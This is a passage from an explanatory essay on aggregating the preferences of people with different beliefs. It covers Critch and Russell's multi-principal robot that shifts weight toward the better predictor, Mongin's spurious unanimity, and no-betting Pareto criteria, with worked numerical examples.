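Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the numbers are reversed and Bob gets it. The robot follows the same policy whenever Alice's starting share of the weight is between 18% and 82%.

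If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, each observation would multiply both weights by the same number. The ratio of the weights would never change, so the robot would in effect be using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The cake example involves only one observation, but a robot that runs for years makes many, and the effects of small disagreements add up. Suppose one overseer thinks that an event has a 55% chance of happening each time, the other thinks 50%, and the first is right. After a thousand observations, the ratio of the first overseer's weight to the second's will typically have grown by a factor of about 150, though luck can make it much more or much less. Critch told Filan (2020), who hosts a podcast on AI research, that the machine settles a little bet at every time step. The overseers stake their influence over the robot on these bets. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations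 of decision theory, half-jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem", after futarchy, the idea of governing through betting markets.

### Turning two decision problems into one

The proof relies mainly on geometry and Bayes' rule. It assumes that the robot can choose randomly between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. If one policy gives Alice and Bob expectations of (29, 18) and another gives (27, 27), the robot can therefore offer any point on the line between them. Plotting all the possible pairs gives a solid polygon, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. Each point on that edge maximizes the weighted sum of expectations for some pair of weights. With equal weights, the bet has the highest sum, 27 + 27 = 54, while the policies on either side of it in the table each total 47.

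In a made-up decision problem, a hidden coin picks either Alice or Bob. The world then works as that person believes it does, and the robot scores that person's utility. If the coin picks Alice with probability $w_A$ and Bob with probability $w_B$, the robot's expected score is $w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B]$, which is the weighted sum from the first step. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for the two people if it is the best policy for a single agent facing this problem.

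In the last step, an agent that can't see the coin uses ordinary updating to learn about it from the cake. If the odds were even at the start, seeing a red cake raises the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side to 90%, so the agent counts her utility nine times as much as Bob's. A single agent's best plan remains the best at each later point, so the agent can apply the formula step by step.

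The weights on what Alice and Bob expected *before* they saw the cake never change. To keep to the plan they voted for, the robot has to shift the weights it puts on their utilities after it sees the cake. If it kept the original equal weights after seeing a red cake, it would cut the cake in half, just as the couple who recalculated after losing the job offer would go to Boston.

The coin doesn't correspond to anything in the real world. Critch points out that taking it literally would confuse what is true with what ought to be, because a red cake would then be evidence that Alice's interests are the right ones to serve. Critch suggests that people torn between several outlooks may update in this way and feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question. But Alice gets the cake only because Bob agreed to the bet, since being good at predicting a cake's colour doesn't make anyone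 more deserving of it.

### What the judge sees

Once the cake is visible, one person has 30 and the other has nothing. Exactly one representative therefore objects to the result, Bob if the cake is red and Alice if it is green.

A judge who adds up utilities objects in both cases, because the bet gives a total of 30 and the split would have given 40. The bet lowers the total, unlike the scanner scheme for the five hospitals, so a judge can object to it without caring about equality. By statewise dominance, the judge should also vote against the bet beforehand, whatever they believe about the colour.

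In advance, Alice expects 27 for herself, but she thinks Bob's prospects are worth only 0.1 × 30 = 3. By her own beliefs, Bob is making a serious mistake, and he thinks the same about her. If each voted on behalf of both of them, they would compare a total of 30 with the bet to 40 without it and vote no, while still disagreeing about the colour. They agree to the bet only because each expects the other to lose.

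This is spurious unanimity in Mongin and Pivato's sense, and no single probability of red would make both of them want the bet. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites a related result that, when people each find a range of probabilities plausible, avoiding bets is efficient only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them.

One defence of the bet is that Bob knew what Alice thought and chose to back his own judgement. We don't usually think that someone who loses money on a horse deserves it back. This defence is good when adults bet their own cake or \$100, but weaker when the stake is years of influence over a powerful system, or when Bob is voting on behalf of people who never agreed to bet.

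Critch doesn't recommend the policy either. In the interview with Filan, Critch says the theorem isn't meant as advice and calls it partly a negative result. It describes what happens if people pursue only agreement. Critch gives the example of a podcast guest who agrees to an interview because they wrongly believe the recording software respects privacy, and suffers for it later. The harm Critch can most easily imagine from the work is that a group adopts the formula because it looks great to everyone, and the members with mistaken beliefs "end up getting really screwed over".

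The bet looks worse still if the robot knows more than its owners. Suppose it knows from the bakery's records that the cake will almost certainly be red. It could tell Bob, but a policy based only on the owners' beliefs has it wait and then give the cake to Alice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) calls the outcome of such bargains socially suboptimal when the machine has better information, and suggests working towards a single set of probabilities. A robot that weighted the two utilities equally and used its own probabilities for everyone would always split the cake, for a total utility of 40, though Alice and Bob would each have voted for something else.

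### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) programmed a simple robot of this kind. It moves one square at a time around a grid adapted from FrozenLake, a standard test environment. The first principal wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the robot to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed one policy for the combined problem and tested it with and without slippery ice.

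In the world where moves always succeed, the robot first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to goal 1. The first principal had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Eight successes multiplied the ratio by $1.25^8$, or about 6, which raised the first principal's share of the weight from 50% to 86%.

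In the slippery world, the robot's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could raise it. The robot went to goal 2.

Because the first principal was certain that every move would succeed, a single failure removed all of that principal's weight. Allowing a 1% chance of failure would have made little difference in the world with eight successes, where the odds would have shifted by a factor of 5.5 instead of 6. If a move had failed after those successes, the first principal would still have had about 22% of the weight, starting from equal shares. Overseers who have to state their beliefs to a system like this should avoid probabilities of 0 and 1.

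The better predictor can also lose for a while through bad luck. Even if the ice is slippery, there is a 17% chance that the first eight moves all succeed and the robot turns towards goal 1. A single failure on the way would turn it back, but it might reach the goal before a move fails.

To find out when a losing principal would be tempted to end the cooperation, the researchers also simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each point along the two routes, in the world that principal believed in, and averaged the rewards. The first principal's expectations collapsed as soon as the first move failed. The second principal's stayed high until the robot changed direction, then fell sharply. By then, the weights had been shifting for eight moves while the robot still seemed to be heading for the right goal, so a principal who watched only the robot's direction would have had no warning.

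This is a small demonstration, with one grid, two goals and a robot that always knows where it is. The NeurIPS (2018) reviewers liked the idea but asked for more varied experiments. One objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the robot calculates its policy from models it has from the start and doesn't learn from rewards. The experiment illustrates the theorem well enough, but it can't show how people would react to losing their influence.

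Little work followed directly. In December 2020, Critch told Filan that individuals from various groups had taken an interest, but no flurry of further work had followed. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, published the same month, also considers one robot that serves several people, but focuses on how their preferences differ.

Pitis found that weights may need to change even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In his example, an agent values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today but loses half its value for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. Playing today and working every day after that scores 3.2, compared with 3.0 for working from the start and 1.0 for always playing. But an agent that uses the same weights every morning will always choose to play, which gives the lowest of the three scores. If it multiplied the weight on play by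 0.5 overnight and the weight on work by 0.9, it would start work on the second day as planned, because working from then on would score 2.70, compared with 2.68 for playing one more day first. Pitis proves that when aims have different discount rates, the combined reward has to depend on what has already happened.

The wider problem was still open in September 2026, when the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* listed conflicts between an AI agent's developers, operators and users as a topic for research. It added that technical methods alone cannot settle whose interests come first, because this is partly a question of governance.

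### Sharing one system or racing to build two

The main argument for these policies is that people who can't agree on a shared system may build separate ones. Critch and Russell mention office software that a team controls, household robots that serve a family, and security systems that several companies or countries share. Their most serious case is two nations that could either build a powerful AI together or race to build it first. In a race, each nation would have less time to make its system safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement by the institute where Critch then worked, describes the aim as finding policies that each party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

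Suppose that without a deal, Alice and Bob will each build a robot and race for the cake. The race ruins some of it, so the winner gets 25 and the loser gets nothing. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 22.5 from the race. Both will then turn down an even split, which is worth 20 to each, but accept the bet on the colour, which is worth 27.

A judge who adds up utilities would still like the split best. But if Alice and Bob won't accept the split, the alternative to the bet is the race. The judge would then approve the bet, because it gives a total of 30 and the race gives 25, whatever the colour and whoever would have won the race.

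In the interview, Critch makes this argument more generally. Negotiators don't know exactly how well each party could do alone. If they leave out a change that would help one party and hurt nobody, the plan may turn out slightly worse for that party than acting alone, and the deal will fall through needlessly. Betting on disagreements is one way to make a plan more attractive to everybody.

I think this is the best reason to take such policies seriously, but correcting Alice's and Bob's beliefs may be a better way to avoid the race. They can't both be 90% likely to win. If someone could persuade them that their chances were even, each would expect only 12.5 from racing and would gladly accept half the cake. One NeurIPS reviewer also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair plan to a more efficient one that favours someone else.

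In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a country that falls behind in an AI race has a reason to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. The United States and China could promise to share their best models, but either could secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to back a single lab that stays ahead of all others. The lab would make one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and each country would get roughly half of the computing power for running it.

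That plan is closer to splitting the cake than to betting on it. Both countries can use the same model because copying software costs almost nothing, whereas Alice and Bob can't both eat the whole cake. Computing power is more like cake, and splitting it equally will appeal to both countries only if neither is too confident of winning the race.

Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the parties should choose. Serving only Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Suppose Bob could get 28 elsewhere. He would reject the bet, which gives him 27, but drawing lots between it and the fourth policy in the table would give him 28 and Alice 22.5. No starting weights single out this mixture, because the weights that allow it make both policies, and every mixture of them, equally good. Critch lists this among six problems that a theory of negotiation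 still has to solve.

### Knowing what the others believe

The theorem relies on Alice and Bob knowing each other's beliefs, which Critch later told Filan is very unrealistic for people. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't disagree if they start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. So Alice and Bob must have started from different priors, which Critch finds plausible for people with different genes and cultures. But he doubts that they would fully understand their disagreement. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress and discover only much later that they mean different things by "distress". If one of them has seen evidence that the other lacks, they may do better to exchange information before they bet.

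The owners also have to tell the robot their beliefs in numbers, and they may not be honest. The cake shows that an owner can gain by lying, although one reviewer thought cheating would not be a problem because an owner gains by providing a model that predicts the observations well. Suppose Bob is still 90% sure of green but tells the robot that he thinks red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are now 0.9 and 0.5, and splitting it scores 28, just above the 27 for giving it all to Alice, so Bob gets half instead of nothing. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and Bob still gets all of it, as he would have if he had been honest.

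The table shows what each of them expects according to their true beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims even odds | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice expects more if she claims even odds, and the same is true for Bob. If both claim even odds, the robot splits the cake and they lose the benefit of the bet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had been honest. Critch's list of unsolved problems includes finding a method that gives people reason to report their beliefs and values truthfully.

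Bob's false report is the average of his belief and Alice's, and the same strategy protects an overseer however long the system runs. Anyone who reports an equal mixture of their own model and a rival's gives every sequence of observations at least half the probability that the rival gives it, so the odds can never move against them by more than a factor of two. Filan makes a similar point about the stock market, where people who know little about individual companies can buy an index fund. Critch replies that nobody becomes a billionaire that way, and worries about markets that keep concentrating resources among the best predictors. With the robot, an honest overseer who is sure of a bad model is most at risk.

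### After losing the bet

Suppose both were honest and the cake is red. Bob gets nothing under the policy, but he would have got 20 under an even split. Critch and Russell say that contracts containing bets could make negotiations more successful, provided people are still willing to honour the contracts after the bets are settled.

If either owner can demand an even split after seeing the cake, the loser always will. The bet is then worth 20 to each, the same as the split. If only Bob has this right, Alice expects just 18 from the bet and should refuse it. If the loser can't get half but can ruin the cake for both, the bet is better than the split only if each thinks there is less than a 26% chance that the other would ruin it.

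Bob has a weaker reason to keep his word here than the husband who lost the job offer. The husband judged his chances correctly and was unlucky, but Bob thought a red cake was very unlikely and may now feel that the bet was a mistake. If the system runs for years, each further wrong prediction leaves him with less influence and less to lose by leaving.

He may also try to avoid losing, for example by painting the cake green. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes the owners do nothing after choosing a policy. Critch and Russell leave for later work the more realistic case in which the owners keep acting in the same world as the machine.

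One way to make a party's promises more reliable is to limit how far its own machines will help break them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions unless that would breach a treaty the state has chosen to be bound by. A state that relied on such agents would find it harder to back out after losing. But they would hold it just as firmly to a bad bargain, so its overseers would need to be more careful about what they approve.

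Another way is to make the bet smaller. Critch suggests adding fairness as a constraint, without saying what form it should take. Suppose the robot can also cut the cake into quarters, with one quarter worth 12 and three quarters worth 26. If the winner gets three quarters and the loser gets one, each expects (0.9 × 26) + (0.1 × 12) = 24.6, which is less than 27 but still better than the split or the race. Bob would then gain only 8 by forcing an even split after a red cake, instead of 20. A judge who adds up utilities would still prefer the split, but by 2 instead of 10.

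## A bridge approved for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob agreed to bet their cake only because each thought the other was wrong about its colour. The same kind of agreement can arise over a public project, where nobody thinks of the vote as a bet. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful way of life. Its neighbour across the river has modernised quickly, at some cost to its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them once the poor country's people agree.

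Both groups vote for the bridge. One expects it to bring in many foreign goods, people and techniques, and hopes these will end a way of life it considers backward. The other thinks the country is too small to interest foreign businesses. It expects the bridge to make life a little easier for the poor and leave the old ways alone, which is what it wants. This is spurious unanimity, because the groups disagree about both what the bridge will do and what would be good. Mongin thinks their vote gives the organisation no reason to build.

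### The bridge in numbers

Let $E$ be the event that the bridge brings in enough foreign business to end the old ways. The modernisers give $E$ a probability of 0.8, and the traditionalists give it 0.2. The modernisers value the end of the old ways at 1 and their survival at 0, while the traditionalists have the opposite values. They expect the same utility from the bridge:

- modernisers: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8
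- traditionalists: (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8

Mongin's algebra compares this with a mirror-image project, which would preserve the old ways if $E$ happened and end them if it didn't. Write $c$ for the end of the old ways and $c'$ for their survival. For someone with probability $p$ and utility $u$, the bridge beats its mirror image by

$$(2p-1)\,[u(c)-u(c')]$$

Both factors are positive for the modernisers and negative for the traditionalists, so the product is 0.6 for each group, and their disagreement about facts cancels out their disagreement about values.

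Suppose that life without the bridge is worth 0.6 to each group. Both approve the bridge, but one will get 1 and the other 0, so one group's representative will object to the result. A judge who adds up utilities will object whichever group loses, because the total falls from 1.2 to 1. But if life without the bridge is worth only 0.4 to each group, the total rises from 0.8 to 1 and the same judge approves. A project approved by spurious unanimity may therefore still be good, and Mongin claims only that the vote doesn't show that it is.

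The disagreement about facts can be much smaller than this. Suppose one person gives rain a 30% chance and another gives it 20%. Consider the event that either it rains, or it stays dry and a die shows 1 or 2. The first person gives this event a probability of 0.3 + (0.7 × 1/3), or 53%, and the second gives it 47%. If their tastes are opposed, they will both prefer a project that depends on this event to the same project with its outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that, on standard assumptions, if two people's probabilities differ at all, there are infinitely many events that one of them considers more than 50% likely and the other less.

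### What agreement has to rest on

Mongin assumes that everyone in the story is rational and asks what could oblige an outside observer, such as the international organisation, to rank the options as the people do. Preferences alone can't oblige the observer to do this. If you prefer reading to exercise, it doesn't follow that you should read more or that libraries deserve more money, even if everybody shares your preference. The observer needs to know the reasons for people's preferences, which in expected utility theory are their probabilities and utilities.

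The observer also has to take those reasons from the people, because the Pareto principle is meant to leave the decision to them. When their reasons conflict, the observer needs a way to choose between them, which the principle doesn't provide. An observer who supports the bridge anyway must have sided with one group about what will happen and what would be good.

Mongin applies this argument to choices without uncertainty too. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old ways and also make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want to end the old ways without helping the poor, who might demand more say in politics if they were better off. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor but keep the old ways. Each group prefers both effects to neither, so both groups support the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement doesn't bind the observer either.

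That seems too strict. Nobody here is mistaken, and neither group will object to the result. People often accept a compromise because they like different parts of it, so if this one didn't count, few compromises would. In the original story, however, one of the groups will get the future it hoped to avoid.

### Why a group can't follow every unanimous vote

Mongin also proved an impossibility theorem about the axioms that the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954. A person whose choices obey these axioms maximises expected utility, and the choices reveal a single set of probabilities and a utility scale. Suppose every member of a group obeys the axioms, and so does the group's own ranking. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough and the group also follows ex ante Pareto, it must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, which Mongin calls dictatorship. A stronger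 version of ex ante Pareto also requires the group to follow anyone who has a preference when nobody prefers the opposite. With that version, no group ranking can meet all these conditions.

A version of the bridge example shows how this happens. Suppose the country has to form its own ranking of the options, and can also have a new hospital, which both groups want equally. It can make any option depend on the roll of a ten-sided die that everyone considers fair.

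1. The country could build the hospital if $E$ happens, or it could build it if the die shows a 1. Both groups prefer to let it depend on $E$, because even the traditionalists give $E$ a 20% chance. If the die's chance were 90% instead, both would prefer the die. Choices like these force the country to give $E$ a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Suppose the country settles on 0.6. Both groups prefer the bridge to its mirror image, so the country must too. As it thinks $E$ is more likely than not, it must prefer the end of the old ways to their survival.
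3. Now change the bridge project so that the old ways end only if $E$ happens and the die shows a number from 1 to 7. The modernisers give this a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the traditionalists give it 0.14, so both still prefer the project to its mirror image. But the country gives it only 0.42. To agree with both groups, it must now prefer the survival of the old ways, which contradicts step 2.

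Similar projects rule out every other probability strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. The country's probability must therefore be 0.8 or 0.2, and the country must also rank the two futures as the group with that probability does.

The agreement in step 1 is genuine, since both groups want the hospital and agree about which condition is more likely. This agreement keeps the country's belief between theirs, and the spurious agreements in steps 2 and 3 then rule out everything except the two groups' own beliefs. Without the spurious agreements, the country could keep its 0.6. Mongin therefore considers a weaker principle that counts a unanimous preference only if people also agree on the underlying rankings of probabilities and utilities. This principle avoids dictatorship, but Mongin rejects it because agreement about probabilities can mislead when people have private information.

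Most writers respond to the theorem by keeping Savage's axioms and giving up ex ante Pareto. To justify this, they must argue that a group should be rational in the same sense as a person. Mongin's argument from reasons supports the same conclusion without this assumption, but it is less precise and depends on what counts as a reason.

### A policy under which both parties can lose

The bridge leaves one group happy, but people with different beliefs can also approve a policy that reduces the total in every state and may leave everyone worse off.

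Suppose companies A and B share an AI system. Under a proposed policy, the system would commit their money before a regulator announces which technical standard will apply. If the policy isn't approved, neither company gains or loses anything.

| State | A's probability | B's probability | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator adopts A's standard | 0.85 | 0.05 | 10 | −12 | −2 |
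| Regulator adopts B's standard | 0.05 | 0.85 | −12 | 10 | −2 |
| Regulator adopts neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Company A expects a net gain of (0.85 × 10) − (0.05 × 12) − (0.10 × 5) = 7.4, and so does B, so both approve. If the regulator then adopts one company's standard, the other company rejects the result, and if it adopts neither, both reject it. A judge who counts the companies' gains and losses equally rejects the result in all three states, so by statewise dominance the judge should have voted no.

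As with the cake, each party expects to gain at the other's expense. A expects B to lose 10.2, which makes the total −2.8. The total is the same under B's beliefs.

This couldn't happen if they had the same beliefs. The hospitals all lost when their cheap supplier failed, but they had agreed on the risk. When everyone uses the same probabilities, the sum of their expected gains is the expected total gain. If that is positive, the total must be positive in at least one state, so a judge who adds up utilities can't reject the result in every state. Here the two figures of 7.4 come from different probabilities, so their sum isn't anyone's expected total gain.

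### Agreement on the probabilities that matter

One remedy is to keep ex ante Pareto but apply it to fewer unanimous votes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain why with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. If both are that confident, both prefer to fight, although their total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

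Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group follow its members' unanimous preference only when they all agree on the probability of every event that affects the outcome. The hospitals' vote on the cheap supplier meets this condition, because everyone put the risk of failure at 5%. The duel and the companies' policy do not meet it. A and B agree on a 10% chance that the regulator will adopt neither standard, but the payoffs also depend on which standard it adopts otherwise, and they disagree about how likely each one is.

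Their theorem shows that if a group satisfies this restricted principle and obeys Savage's axioms, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Its probabilities must also be a weighted average of theirs, even though the principle never applies where members disagree about the probabilities of the relevant events.

The proof starts from events that every member gives a 50% chance. Every member is then indifferent between a bet that yields a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and the reverse bet. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event 50%. Savage's axioms guarantee a large enough range of events to extend this result and show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities and changes in proportion to them. The group's probability must therefore be a weighted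 combination of theirs. The weights add up to one, but ruling out zero or negative weights requires further conditions.

If the two companies count equally, their average beliefs are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Under these averages, the expected value for each company is 4.5 − 5.4 − 0.5 = −1.4, so the group rejects a policy that both members approved. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar case, in which experts all preferred one option but their averaged beliefs and values favoured another. Raiffa thought the averages were right.

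Averaging beliefs is awkward for a system that keeps learning, because the result can depend on whether it averages before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose one overseer gives a hypothesis a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, so the average is 50%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. If they update separately, they reach about 95% and 18%, which average 56%. Updating the original average instead gives 67%.

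Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention a result by Franz Dietrich that uses geometric averages and avoids this problem. In the example, the overseers' odds start at 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, with a geometric mean of 1 to 1. After the evidence, they are 18 to 1 and 2 to 9, with a geometric mean of 2 to 1, which is again 67%. Ordinary averages would also give 67% if the group shifted its weights towards the better predictor, as the robot with the cake does. The group could shift only the weights on beliefs and leave the weights on interests unchanged.

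### One belief under which everyone would gain

Requiring people to agree on the probabilities can block useful deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) give an example in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Agnes has an idea for a company but won't risk her own money. Barry would invest \$1 million in return for half the profit. If the company succeeds, each of them gets \$5 million, and if it fails, Barry loses his million. Agnes thinks it has a 90% chance of success and Barry thinks 30%. The deal doesn't depend on this disagreement, because both would still expect to gain if they shared either estimate, or any other above one in six.

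Gilboa and colleagues therefore require two things before they count a deal as an improvement. Everyone it affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would gain if they all held it. Nobody has to believe those probabilities. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$ and a fallback $f$, there must be a single $p_0$ with

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,[u_i(\pi,s)-u_i(f,s)] > 0 \quad \text{for every affected person } i$$

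The companies' policy fails because A gains only if A's standard is at least 1.2 times as probable as B's, while B gains only if B's is at least 1.2 times as probable as A's. The bet on the cake also fails, because the probability of red would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

They compare two trades to explain why beliefs should matter in this way. In one, someone who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than \$100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to end up with \$1.33. The two trades are mathematically identical, but at least one of Ann's and Bill's probabilities must be wrong, which can't be true of a taste for apples or bananas. This objection is narrower than Mongin's and doesn't apply to the cynics and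 the sentimentalists.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief of this kind exists if and only if, however one weights the people involved, their weighted total utility rises in at least one state. A deal therefore fails the condition exactly when some judge who adds up weighted utilities would see no gain in any state. For the companies, any judge who gives A between about 45% and 55% of the weight would see no gain. A judge who gave A 60% would see a gain if the regulator adopted A's standard. The test doesn't involve comparing the companies' units, because it depends only on whether each company gains.

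A deal that only moves money between people whose positions are already certain is a pure bet, and it can never pass the test. Their expected gains under any shared belief add up to at most zero, so they can't all be positive. If a bookmaker sees two people with known utilities agree to a trade that fails the test, the bookmaker can design a bet that some of the people in the trade would accept even if fully insured, and keep a fee, without knowing anyone's exact beliefs.

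This makes the test practical for an approver. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal to list the possible states, their gains in each, and one belief under which nobody loses. The regulator needs to know the parties' utilities but not their actual beliefs, so the parties have less to gain from lying about what they believe. A body that approves AI policies could ask for the same information.

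The parties could still cheat by adding states to the list. Suppose A and B add a fourth state that both consider impossible, in which each gains 1,000. The policy then passes, because the test allows a shared belief that gives the new state a probability of 1%. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the choice of states needs care. The test also applies only to proposals. If A and B were already committed to their policy and somebody proposed cancelling it, both would vote to keep it.

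Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, avoid the extra state by using only weighted averages of the beliefs people hold. They tell a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet \$100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90% sure he was right. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner had to replace it for \$50. Each therefore expected to gain (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 100) = \$35. But the bet cost them \$50 in total whatever was in the pillow, so it was inefficient under Joe's belief, Bob's belief and any average of the two.

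Gilboa and colleagues prefer to allow beliefs outside the range the parties hold, because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and it is then hard to rule out that they all are. They have a fair point about the truth, but the narrower range looks safer for approving policies because it gives the parties no reason to invent unlikely lucky outcomes.

### Known and nearly known chances

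One could also limit ex ante Pareto to chances that aren't a matter of opinion. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016) separates objective uncertainty, like that of a fair draw, from subjective uncertainty. In its example, a bridge would join a rich island to a crowded industrial mainland. Each community expects most of the traffic to come from its own side and prefers it that way, so both approve the bridge. The government shouldn't treat their agreement as binding, because the direction of the traffic is subjectively uncertain.

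In their preferred solution, the group must respect unanimity once all the subjective questions are settled, whether or not objective chance remains. Under suitable rationality conditions, the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Everyone shares the same probabilities for objective chance, but the group may hold any belief about the subjective questions. If the group also had to respect unanimity while those questions were open, all the members would need the same beliefs.

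Leaving the group's beliefs open is deliberate. Pivato and Tchouante argue that deciding how much each person's interests count is an ethical problem and deciding what to believe is a problem about evidence, so a single theorem shouldn't settle both. In their approach, not even the chances need to be strictly objective. Suppose A and B disagree about a quantity between 0 and 1. A thinks that a value is more likely the larger it is, with probability density $2x$, and B thinks the opposite, with density $2(1-x)$. Here are their probabilities that a given decimal digit is even:

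| Digit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 55% |
| Second | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Third | 49.95% | 50.05% |

The further along the digit is, the closer they come to agreeing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it will spin. Pivato and Tchouante apply ex ante Pareto only to preferences that hold in the limit of such a sequence. This again makes the group's utility a weighted sum and leaves its beliefs open. The result also holds for many people who don't maximise expected utility. A separate theorem requires the group to respect unanimity in choices with only two outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. This keeps the group's beliefs within the range of the members' beliefs but doesn't determine how to weigh their interests.

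The restrictions differ in which votes they allow to settle a matter:

| What the vote needs besides unanimity | Medicines at an agreed 5% risk | Agnes's company | The companies' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Agreement on the relevant probabilities | Settled | Open | Open |
| One belief under which all gain | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Objective chances | Settled only if the 5% is objective | Open | Open |

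"Open" means the group needs some other reason to approve, which it will often have. The five hospitals only had an opinion about where the flu would strike, so their vote for the nurse policy wouldn't settle the matter if the chances had to be objective. But that policy raises total utility in every state, so a judge who adds up utilities can approve it without using probabilities.

### Agreement among people who are unsure

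All this assumes that people have exact probabilities, but many overseers will find a range of probabilities plausible. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition may be too narrow for such people. Uncertain beliefs also create a kind of spurious unanimity that doesn't require people to disagree about the facts.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one state the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of the state that favors Ann could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Each judges one option at least as good as another only if that holds for every probability in that range.

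At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 70) = 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't either, because he expects 10 if the probability is 0.2. They have the same range of beliefs but rely on opposite ends of it. Suppose the group must respect this kind of agreement too, so that it can't call the status quo at least as good if no member does. If it has to rank the two options, it must put the reform first, even though the reform lowers the total by 40 in both states.

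Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if tastes are diverse enough, a group that follows this rule can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people share one exact set of probabilities. Otherwise, one person's tastes must decide everything. This is a reason to be wary of any procedure that treats a lack of objections as approval, since Ann and Bob might both stay silent because they are unsure.

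Their remedy is to apply the rule only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Suppose the reform would give both politicians 30 in one state and −70 in the other. It is then worth adopting only if the probability of the good state is at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither judges the reform to be at least as good as the status quo. If the group used only Ann's most optimistic figure, 0.8, it would approve the reform anyway, which the rule forbids. In general, if we pick any one belief that each member finds plausible, the group must treat some weighted average of those beliefs as plausible, so it can't discard a belief that everyone finds plausible.

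They also extend a condition from Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu under which each person assesses a plan using everyone's beliefs in turn. Agnes and Barry's deal passes because both would gain whether the probability is 30% or 90%. The companies' policy fails, and it would still fail if we added an imaginary state that both consider impossible.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own values. An overseer might have several plausible utility functions because they can't decide how much speed matters compared with accuracy. The group again can't call one option at least as good as another if none of its members does. This rule no longer leads to dictatorship, as long as there are two outcomes that every plausible utility function ranks the same way. But whichever plausible utility function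 is picked for each member, the group's own set must include some weighted sum of those picked. The group therefore can't ignore a view of the trade-off that every member takes seriously.

### Letting people bet

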